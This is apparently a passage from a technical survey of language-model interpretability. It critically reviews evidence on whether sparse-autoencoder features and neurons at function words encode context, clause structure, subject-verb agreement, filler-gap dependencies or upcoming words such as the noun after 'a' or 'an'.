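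In ModernBERT, function words caught up at the same layers where determiners' neighbours changed. In BigBird, accuracy followed the neighbour changes of all three function-word classes, although the comparison was with the last layer instead of the first. Accuracy was also higher in layers with lower intrinsic dimension, especially for function words. The classifier was predicting medical specialties, although the paper's main text describes these as the layers where grammatical role is easiest to decode. The evidence therefore links compression to topic, but leaves open whether compression is related to resolving grammatical relations.

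Decoders may gather topics at function words too, as Razzhigaev and colleagues' results for determiners suggest, though those results don't show at what depth.

### Features at different depths

These studies all compare whole vectors. Ma and colleagues instead examined SAE features, plotting their token concentration and entropy at every layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with worked reasoning. Features in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in the early or late layers, so they were the least tied to particular tokens. Ma and colleagues report similar trends in other models.

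They give figures only for a narrower set, the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text at each of three layers. The table shows their average concentration. The lowest value in each row comes from about halfway up the model, since Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers and Gemma-3-12B has 48.

| Model and text | Layer 17 | Layer 22 | Layer 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B, maths | 0.402 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
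| Gemma-3-4B, general questions | 0.639 | 0.690 | 0.674 |
| Gemma-3-12B, maths | 0.529 | 0.461 | 0.521 |
| Gemma-3-12B, general questions | 0.641 | 0.622 | 0.714 |

Concentration scores generally vary more with the choice of text than with the choice of layer, so a score from one dataset is, on its own, weak evidence about the effect of depth. The curve also includes all features, not just those that fire on function words.

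High concentration may have different causes in the early and late layers. An early feature tied to "the" is probably detecting that word. A late one might be predicting a noun, since nouns tend to follow a small set of words such as "the", "a" and "of", but it would still look like a word detector on this measure.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) describes what features respond to in each of the 16 layers (0 to 15) of Llama 3.2 1B. The SAEs were trained on the output of each layer's MLP, so their features represent what the MLP adds at that layer rather than everything in the residual stream. The researchers looked for features that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens in one language and much less often in 14 others, and found 540 among about two million.

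For English, they report the following progression:

| Layers | What the English features respond to, according to their labels |
| --- | --- |
| 0 and 2 | function words, punctuation, parts of words and short common phrases |
| 4 and 8 | phrases of several words and whole clauses, including idioms |
| 15 | lists, formal and conversational style, and the flow of dialogue |

In one example sentence, features in layers 0 to 2 fired on the commas and on "has", "been", "the", "for", "of" and "and". A feature in layer 4 fired on longer segments that each form a unit of meaning. In layer 15, features were active across almost the whole sentence.

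This fits the idea that models process words first and larger structures later, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels from the 40 examples on which each feature fired most strongly. When a language model used the labels to predict where the features would fire, its median accuracy was about 75 percent, where chance is 50 percent. It missed roughly a third of the cases in which a feature fired, often the weaker ones. A feature that is active on nearly every token of a sentence also gives a labelling model very little evidence for choosing a label.

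The progression also partly reflects how Andrylie and colleagues wrote their summary, which concentrates on what is new at each depth. They note that many concepts from the early layers persist in later ones. At layer 15, the labels of the two features they present as detectors of conversational and formal style still mention function words. Both include conjunctions, along with pronouns and auxiliaries for one and prepositions for the other. The two features may each respond to a particular mix of such words, which differs between a phone call and a government report.

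In other languages, function words are harder to assign to the early layers. In French and Spanish, basic function words appear in the labels early on, but a wider range of prepositions, conjunctions and pronouns appears only from about layer 11. In German, function words appear in the descriptions of layers 8 and 9, and markers of subordinate clauses appear from layer 10 on. If the labels are right, common single words appear in earlier layers than words that link clauses, at least in these languages.

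The method would also miss any grammatical feature that several languages share. If a relative-clause feature fired in English, French and German, for example, Andrylie and colleagues would not count it as specific to any of them. They found that features shared by at least nine of the 15 languages are mostly in the early and middle layers, but they didn't interpret those features in detail.

### What "deep" means

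Layer numbers aren't comparable across models. Layer 15 is the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, but in Llama 3.2 3B it is about halfway up, where the intrinsic dimension of every word class peaks. Relative depth also means different things in encoders and decoders. BERT is trained to recover masked words from the context on both sides, so its final vector at each position is still about the token there. A decoder instead uses its final vector at "the" to predict the next token.

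This helps to explain two findings that appear to conflict. Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's vectors depend most on context in the last layer, whereas Ma and colleagues found that late features in Gemma are tied more closely to particular tokens than middle ones are. A late feature might fire only on "the", and only when the model predicts that an organisation's name will follow. Such a feature would have high token concentration and would also make the vector for "the" vary with context.

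Andrylie and colleagues found a similar shift towards output when they calculated which tokens their features promote. Features in the shallower layers promoted generic tokens, often from mixed languages, while those in the deeper layers increasingly promoted words in the language of the input.

In a decoder, then, the middle layers are a more promising place than the late ones to look for clause structure or topic at a function word. A late-layer feature on "the" may represent either of these, but the first explanation to rule out is that it predicts the next word. The experiment on medical abstracts doesn't change this, because it tested the late layers of encoders, which don't predict the next word.

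## Do features on function words carry clause structure?

Some features on function words seem to carry clause structure, but in the best-studied cases much of the structural signal is on nearby nouns and verbs. In Pythia-70M, features on words such as "near" and "that" appear to help match a verb to a distant subject. In the larger Pythia-1b, neurons on the subject noun and at the point of prediction account for most of the same behaviour. The strongest evidence for a function word comes from "the" in clauses that begin with "who" or "what", where changing a single direction in the vector for "the" affects whether the model predicts an object after the verb.

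### Scoring features for agreement

After "The secretaries near the cars", the next verb should be "have", because it agrees with "secretaries" and not with the nearer noun "cars". Marks and colleagues looked for the SAE features that allow Pythia-70M to get this right. They paired each sentence with one that differs only in the subject's number, here "The secretary near the cars". They then measured how strongly the model leans towards the verb that would be wrong for the plural sentence:

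$$m = \log p(\text{has}) - \log p(\text{have})$$

To score a feature at a given word, they used activation patching. The feature takes the strength it has in the singular sentence while the model processes the plural one, and the resulting change in $m$ is the feature's indirect effect (IE). Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effect from slopes:

$$\text{IE} = m(\text{plural},\, f = f_{\text{sing}}) - m(\text{plural}) \;\approx\; (f_{\text{sing}} - f_{\text{plur}})\,\bar{s}$$

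Here $f_{\text{sing}}$ and $f_{\text{plur}}$ are the feature's strengths in the two sentences, and $\bar{s}$ is the average slope of $m$ as the strength moves from one to the other. As an invented example, suppose a feature at "near" has strength 3 in the plural sentence and 1 in the singular one, and each extra unit of strength lowers $m$ by 0.2. Patching the strength from 3 to 1 then raises $m$ by 0.4, so the feature was helping the model predict "have".

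The features with large effects and the links between them form a circuit. For sentences with a prepositional phrase or relative clause between the subject and the verb, Marks and colleagues kept features and SAE error terms with an effect larger than 0.1 in either direction.

### From "secretaries" to "have"

The plural and singular sentences are still identical at "The", so no feature there can have an effect. Features at "secretaries" respond to the noun's number. Marks and colleagues label some features at "near" as detectors for the start of a prepositional phrase or relative clause. At "cars", attention brings in the subject's number, and other features promote the matching verb forms.

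The circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" works in much the same way, with the boundary features on "that". Marks and colleagues describe two pathways through it. In one, features for the subject's number promote matching verbs directly. In the other, the boundary features help move information about the number to the end of the clause.

The circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses share over 85 percent of their features, and many of the same features respond to both prepositions and relative pronouns. A detector for the word "that" wouldn't respond to prepositions, so this is good evidence that these features represent something more general than a single word. But "near" and "that" both come directly after the subject noun in these sentences, so a feature that detects the word after a noun would also fit these results, as it did in the two-by-two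 test.

A feature's score is proportional to the difference in how strongly it fires on the singular and plural sentences. A feature that fired equally on "near" after "secretary" and "secretaries" would score zero, even if the model relied on it heavily. So the boundary features in the circuit must respond to the subject's number as well as to the boundary. This is consistent with the idea that they help carry number, but it means "boundary detector" describes only part of what they do.

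A pure boundary detector would also be hard to find by removing features. Marks and colleagues test a circuit by setting everything outside the circuit to its average value at each token position. All the test sentences of one type have a preposition or relative pronoun in the same position, so the average preserves the information that a phrase starts there. Comparing sentences with and without an intervening phrase would better test whether the model uses the boundary itself.

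They summarised how much of the model's behaviour a circuit $C$ explains as its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the score of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every feature set to its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Across four types of agreement sentence, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the behaviour, while individual neurons needed a set of about 1,500 to explain half. These figures leave out the first layers, where most features respond to particular words. The relative-clause circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted in detail was less complete. It had 86 parts and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the boundary features belong to a plausible but partial account.

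*RelP* (2025) later used a different way of estimating effects and also found compact agreement circuits. It studied the same model and SAEs, so it supports the method more than it extends the finding.

### Agreement in larger models

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained their own SAEs on Pythia-70M and traced number through phrases such as "the men in the park". When they removed plural features from the subject noun, the model produced singular verbs. Removing singular features had less effect. They suggest that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default, and they report similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They also note that in Pythia-70M, only some of the features active on plural nouns affect the verb.

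These interventions show that the noun's number matters, but they don't measure how much of that information passes through the function words in between. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied Pythia-1b on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and built a circuit from individual neurons rather than SAE features. The circuit has ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the last word before the verb, but no neurons at the preposition.

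Yao and colleagues measured the gap in log probability between the right verb and the wrong one, which averaged 3.48 in the full model. When they set the circuit to its average activity, the gap fell to 0.76, a drop of 78 percent. When they gave the circuit its activity from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number, the gap became −2.29, which is 83 percent of the way to a full reversal. They found the circuit using sentences with prepositional phrases, but it had similar effects in relative clauses and in sentences from Wikipedia.

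| Sentences | Drop when the circuit is averaged (%) | Shift when its activity is swapped (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase | 78 | 83 |
| Relative clause, subject missing | 86 | 89 |
| Relative clause, object missing | 76 | 80 |
| No intervening phrase | 67 | 78 |
| Wikipedia | 73 | 82 |

The result shows that most of the behaviour can be explained without a special set of neurons at the preposition, but the preposition may still play a role. Yao and colleagues say that neurons there also carry agreement information, though they left that position out of the circuit. The attention head could also be getting some of the number information from "to", because they changed the head's whole output, not just the part that comes from the subject.

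The ten subject neurons are active on plural nouns, while singular nouns activate them about as much as non-nouns do. This fits Solinsky and Pakhomov's finding that plural is the marked value. A single direction carried nearly all of the attention head's effect on agreement. So in this model, a simple mechanism carries the subject's number to the verb, and the intervening phrase seems to make little difference to how it works.

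The parts of a circuit can change while the model's behaviour stays much the same. Yao and colleagues found that Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training. Its accuracy changed little after that, but a different attention head gradually took over the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a similar pattern in five fully trained models. The connections in the agreement circuits differed between sentences with common nouns and sentences with rare nouns, but circuits found with one set of nouns worked well on the others. A boundary feature in one circuit may therefore be one of several parts that could do the same job.

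### Garden-path sentences

Besides tracking the subject for agreement, a model must track a choice between structures in garden-path sentences. In "After the politician signed the bill", "the bill" may be what the politician signed or, if the next word is "was", the subject of a new clause. In "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" may likewise be what the guitarist knew or the subject of a clause such as "the song was too long".

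*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* used 24 sentences of each type and compared the probability of "was" with that of a comma in the first type and a full stop in the second. Pythia-70M gave more probability to the continuation that makes the noun an object in the "politician" sentences, and to the one that makes it a new subject in the "guitarist" sentences.

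The paper then scored each feature by setting it to zero. Unlike patching between two similar sentences, this can reveal features that are active in both. The paper found 65 features with large effects for the first type and 155 for the second. The researchers labelled them all by hand because language models had labelled syntactic features poorly.

Most of the features were word detectors in the embeddings or the first two layers, including one that fires only on "the". That word is equally compatible with both parses, yet its detector influenced which one the model preferred. An effect on a syntactic choice is therefore not enough to make a feature syntactic. Features with clearer links to structure appeared in the upper layers:

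| Feature | Fires on | Parse it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 3, no. 835 | subjects of clauses that complete a verb | "the song" begins a new clause |
| Layer 4, no. 8505 | object nouns and nouns in prepositional phrases | "the bill" or "the song" is an object |
| Layer 4, no. 14907 | words that could end a subordinate clause | depends on whether it fires on "signed" or "bill" |

None of these is a function-word feature. In the example sentences, they matter at the verb and the final noun. This is reasonable for a decoder, which at "the" in "signed the" hasn't yet reached the noun that will be an object or a subject. The feature for clause endings also has no access to later words, so it fires wherever a clause could end, including some places where the clause continues.

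To test the labels, the researchers changed groups of features in Pythia-70M. In the "politician" sentences, they switched subject features on and object features off at "bill", and moved the clause-ending signal from "bill" to "signed". The model then gave "was" the higher probability. They also made the opposite changes to subject and object features at "song" and switched off features for verbs that take a clause, after which the model gave a full stop the higher probability. Changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The result also held on nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, an important check because the features came from a small set.

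In Gemma-2-2B, the effect on the "guitarist" sentences is harder to interpret. The intervention raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but the model's top prediction was probably some other word. Such a large disturbance is weaker evidence that the features simply select one parse or the other.

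### Does the model hold both parses?

In Pythia-70M, the ambiguous sentences activated, on average, more than half of the features for each parse. The two averages could not both exceed 50 percent if every sentence activated features for only one parse, so at least some sentences must have activated features for both. Syntactic probes also assigned some probability to both parses.

This is good evidence that the model contains information about both possibilities, but it doesn't show that the model compares two complete parses. Features for "possible object" and "possible subject" could each adjust the prediction without belonging to a larger representation of the sentence. The researchers draw a similar distinction between representing an ambiguity and recognising it.

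The circuits are incomplete. For Pythia-70M, their faithfulness was 0.20 on the "guitarist" sentences and 3.48 on the "politician" sentences. A value of 3.48 means that the circuit had a much stronger preference than the full model, probably because it left out many features that push the other way. For Gemma-2-2B, the values were 0.07 and 0.23. Getting faithfulness close to 1 required hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

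Gemma also made little use of the features when answering questions about complete garden-path sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, since someone fed the chicken to the boy. Gemma answered 71 to 83 percent of such questions correctly, depending on the sentence type. The circuits for answering them shared almost no features with the circuits for predicting the next word, and changing the subject and object features barely affected accuracy. Many of the most important features for answering the questions simply promoted "Yes" or "No".

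An early parse may still affect later text. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tests 24 models with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", in which "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted". It reports that the abandoned parse affects later predictions. A decoder can't revise the vector at "deer" after reading "ran", so it can still use the original vector when processing later words. This needn't conflict with the results for Gemma, because the abandoned parse could influence how the model continues a later sentence without determining its answer to a yes-or-no question.

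### Words that stand for a gap

In "I know who the man liked", nothing follows "liked" because "who" already stands for the person he liked. Linguists call "who" the filler and the missing object the gap. Between the filler and the gap, a model has to remember that the clause will lack an object. This is a better case for function words carrying clause structure, because the filler is often a function word and the information has to pass across or around the words after it.

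*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tested seven such constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each sentence with a gap is paired with a similar sentence without one, and all the pairs end in nearly the same words. The table shows the expected next word in brackets.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap |
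| --- | --- | --- |
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] |
| Direct question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] |
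| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] |

For each position and layer, Boguraev and colleagues searched for one direction that distinguishes the two kinds of sentence. Let $\mathbf{b}$ be the vector at a word in the sentence without a gap, and $\mathbf{s}$ the vector at the matching word in the sentence with one. Their intervention replaces $\mathbf{b}$ with

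$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + \big((\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{a}\big)\,\mathbf{a}$$

The intervention copies the value along a direction $\mathbf{a}$ from one sentence into the other and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The direction was trained so that the model would predict a gap where it had predicted an object, and vice versa. If a direction trained on questions also works on clefts, the model probably represents something the two constructions share.

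In single-clause sentences, the directions transferred significantly better to other filler-gap constructions than to two control tasks, at every position from the filler to the verb. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other had similar next words, such as "him" after a verb that needs an object, so a general tendency to predict those words can't easily explain the transfer.

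The result at "the" is the most relevant to function words. Both "know who the man liked" and "know that the man liked" contain "the man", so the difference between the two vectors at "the" must come from earlier text. Changing the vector there affects the model's prediction two words later, at "liked". Neither a word detector nor a simple expectation about the next word explains this effect. The vector at this "the" contains information related to the clause's structure, and the model can use it.

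Boguraev and colleagues found the same kind of transfer at the noun and the verb, so that information isn't unique to function words. It also seems more tied to particular constructions before the verb. At the filler, at "the" and at the noun, directions worked better on the constructions they were trained on than on new ones, but at the verb this advantage was not statistically significant. The signal may therefore be most general at the verb, where the model has to predict whether an object follows.

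At every position, transfer was stronger when both sentences involved people or both involved things, as with "who" and "what", even within one construction. A missing object has the same syntax whether its filler is a person or a thing, so the directions probably encode the filler's meaning as well as structure.

Boguraev and colleagues also measured how well a direction trained on each construction worked on the others. Directions from frequent constructions tended to transfer slightly better, and rare constructions benefited more from directions trained on other constructions. Relative clauses were an exception. They were the most frequent construction in the English text used to estimate frequency, but directions trained on them didn't transfer widely. The researchers suggest that this is because relative clauses attach to a noun and differ from the rarer constructions in other ways too.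 Given the limited transfer, "who" in a relative clause and "who" in a question probably don't activate exactly the same structural signal.

Transfer across clauses was weaker. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the gap is still open at the second "the". If the model had one general signal for an open gap, a direction trained at "the" in short sentences should work at both instances of "the". It worked at the first, but a decoder has only the preceding words as input, and these don't yet show that a second clause will follow. The effect then dropped from the first verb to the second "the" and recovered towards the final verb. The signal at "the" may therefore depend on how near the gap is likely to be, or on the kinds of verb that have appeared.

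As with steering, these results show that the model responds to a direction but not that it normally relies on that direction. Transfer to new constructions makes a coincidence less likely. But these directions aren't SAE features, and this work didn't test whether an SAE has a feature that fires on "the" only after a word such as "who".

### LinguaLens

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) did search for SAE features. They covered far more of grammar and used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. They chose 99 properties of English and 46 of Chinese, from plural nouns and relative clauses to politeness. For each property, they collected 50 sentences that have it and changed each sentence as little as possible to remove it. For example, changing "is eaten" to "eats" removes the passive.

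They counted a feature as on in a sentence if its strength was at least its median. They then calculated two probabilities across the pairs:

$$PS = P(\text{on in original} \mid \text{off in edited}), \qquad PN = P(\text{off in edited} \mid \text{on in original})$$

$PS$ measures whether the property is enough to turn the feature on, and $PN$ measures whether the property is necessary. The overall score is their harmonic mean, $2 \cdot PS \cdot PN/(PS + PN)$, which is high only if both are high. Suppose that in 50 pairs, a feature is on in 40 originals and 8 edited sentences, including both sentences in 6 pairs. Then $PS$ is 34/42, or 0.81, $PN$ is 34/40, or 0.85, and the score is 0.83. GPT-4o checked the ten highest-scoring features for each property. The features it selected for English syntax averaged 0.82, compared with 0.75 for word forms such as the past tense.

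These scores don't distinguish a feature for a construction from a feature for its function words. Removing a passive usually removes a form of "be", and removing a relative clause usually removes "who" or "that", so a detector for one of those words could score as well as a feature for the construction. Each score also applies to the whole sentence, so we can't tell from a high score whether the feature fires on the function word, the verb or several words at once. Sentences that keep "who" but change its role, as in the two-by-two test, would help with both problems.

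Jing and colleagues also changed features while the model was generating text. They set a feature's value to 10 to strengthen the property or to 0 to weaken it, and GPT-4o judged whether the property became more or less prominent in the output. The table gives the percentage of successful changes, with random features from the same layer for comparison.

| Property | Layer | Strengthened (%) | Random (%) | Weakened (%) | Random (%) |
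| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past tense | 8 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 18 | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 22 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 26 | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 31 | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

Of the features tested in LinguaLens, those for linking verbs such as "is" come closest to function-word features. Strengthening them had a clear effect, but setting them to zero had an effect only 8 points larger than doing the same to random features, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 trials. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features compensate when one is missing. LinguaLens doesn't report this test for relative clauses or other complex constructions, so it gives causal evidence about linking verbs but not about clause structure.

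Finally, they divided the model's 32 layers into four stages, according to which properties had the most frequent and strongest features:

| Layers | Stage | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | word forms and basic syntax | past tense, plural nouns, linking verbs, passive voice |
| 3–8 | complex constructions | relative clauses, clefts, coordination |
| 9–16 | discourse and social use | questions, discourse markers, coordination |
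| 17–31 | deeper meaning and rhetoric | metaphor, personification, politeness |

The stages come from 50 English sentences and describe what is most prominent at each depth, so they don't show that syntax disappears after layer 8. Coordination appears in two stages, and the linking-verb features that Jing and colleagues strengthened were in layer 18, long after the stage that includes linking verbs. The stages also use the same features as the scores, so relative clauses could appear early because those features detect the words "who" and "that".

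One of their examples does look at individual words. In a sentence with a pronoun that refers to an apple, a feature for "apple" was inactive on the pronoun at layer 6 but active at layer 15. Finding the right noun may require some information about the sentence's structure. But the feature represents the apple, so even here a function word's vector can reflect structure through content picked up from another word.

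## Do these features carry the context and the next word instead of grammar?

The vector at a function word often holds information about earlier text and upcoming words, but this doesn't rule out grammatical information, because in a decoder anything the vector at "the" holds about clause structure also has to come from the preceding words. The best evidence for anticipation is that features for an upcoming noun affect whether the model picks "a" or "an". The broader claim that very common tokens have special access to a model's features rests largely on a count that word frequency alone could produce.

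### The function token hypothesis

In *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) propose the function token hypothesis, under which very frequent tokens have two roles. When a model processes text, these tokens activate the features from earlier text that best predict what comes next. During training, the difficulty of predicting the word after them drives the model to learn new features.

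They define function tokens by frequency alone, as the most frequent tokens that together make up 40 percent of a billion-token sample of web text. This gives 122 tokens, most of which are function words or punctuation marks. But the list also includes "people", "time", "said", several digits and the ending "ing", and it leaves out less common function words such as "because", "although" and "she". A result about function tokens may therefore not hold for function words.

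Zhang and colleagues ran 10,000 documents, or about 5 million tokens, through Gemma-2-9B to see which tokens activate which features. They used SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31, each with about a million directions. They linked a token to a feature if the feature fired on that token at least once, so one firing counted as much as a thousand. The table shows the percentage of active features linked to at least one of the tokens included so far, as they add the most common tokens in turn.

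| Tokens included so far | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| full stop | 23.2 | 51.3 | 37.2 |
| and comma | 32.0 | 62.5 | 49.8 |
| and "the" | 36.9 | 66.9 | 55.2 |
| and newline | 39.7 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| and "and", "to", "of", white space, "a", "in" | 48.5 | 76.5 | 68.3 |

At layer 20, ten tokens reach more than three quarters of the active features, and Zhang and colleagues describe this as universal access to the feature space. Much of this coverage comes from punctuation. The full stop reaches half of the features, while the six function words together add only 8.4 percentage points. They would add more if they came first in the table, because many features fire on both "the" and the full stop.

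### What frequency alone would produce

A token that occurs more often has more chances to coincide with any given feature. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and has no preference for any particular token. If a token occurs $n$ times, the probability that the feature fires on it at least once is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.00001)^n$$

$P$ is 86 percent for a token that occurs 200,000 times, roughly as often as the comma occurs in 5 million tokens, and 0.5 percent for a token that occurs 500 times. The graph would link the feature to the common token and almost certainly not to the rare one, although the feature has the same relationship to both.

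The coverage of the ten tokens is no more surprising. In the web text that Zhang and colleagues counted, the ten most frequent tokens make up about 19 percent of the total. If a feature fires only seven times in the sample, on tokens chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is among those ten is $1 - 0.81^7$, or about 77 percent. That is close to the figure for layer 20. If most features fire far more often than this, chance would give higher coverage than Zhang and colleagues found, and we would need to explain why so many features don't fire on any of the ten tokens.

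Zhang and colleagues also report that the number of features per token follows a power law, in which a few tokens have very many features and most have few. They leave the reason open. Token frequencies also follow a power law, so frequency may explain much of this pattern.

A count-matched control would compare tokens over the same number of occurrences. For example, one could count the different features that fire on 500 occurrences of "of" and on 500 of "Tokyo". If "of" still had many more, its vectors would indeed vary more from one occurrence to the next. The two samples should also come from the same number of documents. "Of" appears in 88 percent of documents, while "Tokyo" is concentrated in a few, so 500 occurrences of "Tokyo" might cover only a few topics. A second control would keep the number of times each feature fires but shuffle those firings randomly over the text, which would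 show how much coverage comes from frequency alone. Zhang and colleagues report neither control.

Even a count-matched result could partly reflect how SAEs learn, since they tend to split features for common words by subject area. At layer 20, "and" adds only 0.7 points to the coverage of the four tokens before it, but those 0.7 points represent more than 6,000 features.

Frequency doesn't easily explain the differences between layers, because the tokens and their counts are the same at every layer. The higher coverage at layer 20 is consistent with Ma, Liang and colleagues' finding that middle-layer features are the least tied to particular tokens, but it could also mean that more features are active per token in the layer 20 SAE. Frequency is less of a problem for Razzhigaev and colleagues' evidence that determiners hold a lot of recoverable context, because their measure averages over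 individual tokens instead of adding up everything a token ever activates.

### Steering at the final newline

Zhang and colleagues also followed three features in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, which they label "Speak Chinese", "Russia" and "UK". In the prompt "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", the first feature became active at "Chinese" and the second at "Russia". Both features then reappeared at tokens such as the colon, "the" and a newline. When the question was about the UK instead, the same tokens carried a different combination of features. Information from content words therefore reaches function tokens in these prompts, but two prompts are too few to show how general this is.

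The researchers then tested whether adding the features to the model's activity changed its answers. When asked where Mount Fuji is, the model normally answers "Japan". With the "Speak Chinese" feature added, it gave the Chinese word for Japan, and with the "Russia" feature it answered "Russia". With "Speak Chinese" and "UK" together, it gave the Chinese word for the UK. When asked to name a university, the model with the "Russia" feature answered "Moscow State University", so the feature did more than make it produce the word "Russia".

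In every case, Zhang and colleagues added the features at the newline that ends the prompt, where the model predicts the first word of its answer. A strong feature added there would probably affect the answer whatever the token was. They didn't steer at a preposition or an article, or at a content word in the same position for comparison. They illustrate their hypothesis with the word "in", which is supposed to combine features for J.K. Rowling and for locations so that the model predicts "Britain". The steering experiments don't test anything like this. Comparing prompts that end in "in" with prompts that end in a noun would be a fairer test.

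The way they chose the features also favours this result. For "Speak Chinese", they took the model's activity at the final newline of a prompt that requests Chinese and added it at the final newline of 20 prompts that don't. This worked best at layer 26, so they searched that layer for the feature responsible for the effect. A feature chosen this way is very likely to steer well at a newline.

### Losses during training

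To test the second half of the hypothesis, Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch on 627 billion tokens. One has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and the other has 1.5 billion parameters and two layers. They divided the prediction loss into four groups by whether the current token and the next one were function or content tokens.

| Current token | Next token | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 8B | Improvement |
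| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| content | function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| function | function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 0.25 |
| content | content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 0.61 |
| function | content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 0.61 |

Predicting a content token after a function token is the hardest task. Its loss of 4.27 is equivalent to choosing among about 70 equally likely tokens, compared with about 22 for a loss of 3.08. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this task dominates training and causes function tokens to bring together the most predictive features.

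Part of the gap between the last two rows may come from how models divide words into tokens. Every token outside the list of 122 counts as a content token, including pieces of words, and the second half of a long word is often easy to predict from the first. The larger model improved by the same 0.61 in both rows, so there is no sign that its extra capacity helped more at function tokens.

A high loss doesn't necessarily have a strong influence on learning either. Some of the loss comes from uncertainty that no model could remove, because the preceding text often leaves many nouns possible after "the". Zhang and colleagues didn't try a more direct test, which would be to train a model while ignoring its errors on content tokens that follow function tokens, and then check whether function tokens still gathered context.

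They counted the smaller model's features at three points in training and found that the number grew. But they also lowered the penalty on active features from 10 to 4 and then to 2.5 to keep reconstruction quality similar. A lower penalty allows more features to be active, so the growth may not come entirely from the model.

Still, function-word features plausibly carry information about the context and the next word, because a decoder predicts the next word from the vector at the current one. A preposition such as "of" and its grammatical role are not enough to predict the next noun well, so a decoder that predicts it well must have some context in the preposition's vector. But this is also true of content words such as "nuclear", which could be followed by "submarine" or "family".

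### A neuron that predicts "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a convenient way to test whether a model anticipates its next word, because the choice depends on a word the model hasn't produced yet. To write "an apple", a model has to favour "apple", or at least words that begin with a vowel sound, before it writes the article.

*We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a post from 2023, studied this choice in GPT-2 Large. Its prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64 percent. With "lemon" in place of "apple", it preferred "a". The researchers then copied parts of the model's activity from the apple run into the lemon run and measured how much of the preference for "an" came back:

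$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}$$

Here $D$ is the model's score for "an" minus its score for "a". Copying a single neuron in layer 31 recovered 50 percent of the difference, about as much as copying the output of that layer's whole MLP. The neuron's output points strongly in the direction that raises the score of "an". Attention in layer 26 seemed to carry information about "apple" to the word "picked".

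One prompt can't show what the neuron usually does, so the researchers also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction. "An" occurred 12,000 times in the text, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times. The researchers suggest that smaller models often predict "a" instead because it is more common. They had first tried GPT-2 Small, but gave up because they couldn't find a prompt that made it predict "an".

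In this prompt, the neuron is active on "picked", the word before "an". A feature that predicts a function word will usually fire on some other word, so the texts that activate it may look random until someone checks what comes next. For the same reason, a feature that fires on "an" may be predicting the noun that follows.

### Planning for a noun

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the features behind this choice in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a representation of a future word as planning only if it causes the model both to produce that word and to produce suitable words before it. The second condition excludes cases in which the model represents a future word but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a feature for Austin could be active at "Texas", but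 the model doesn't need that feature to produce "is".

Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the intended answer is "an accountant". The answer needs "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. In the "a" cases, all the models chose the correct article more than 80 percent of the time. In the "an" cases, the two smallest models always chose "a", the 4B and 8B models did better, and only the 14B model passed 80 percent. The smaller models usually produced the intended noun when given the correct article, so their errors weren't mainly due to an inability to identify the noun.

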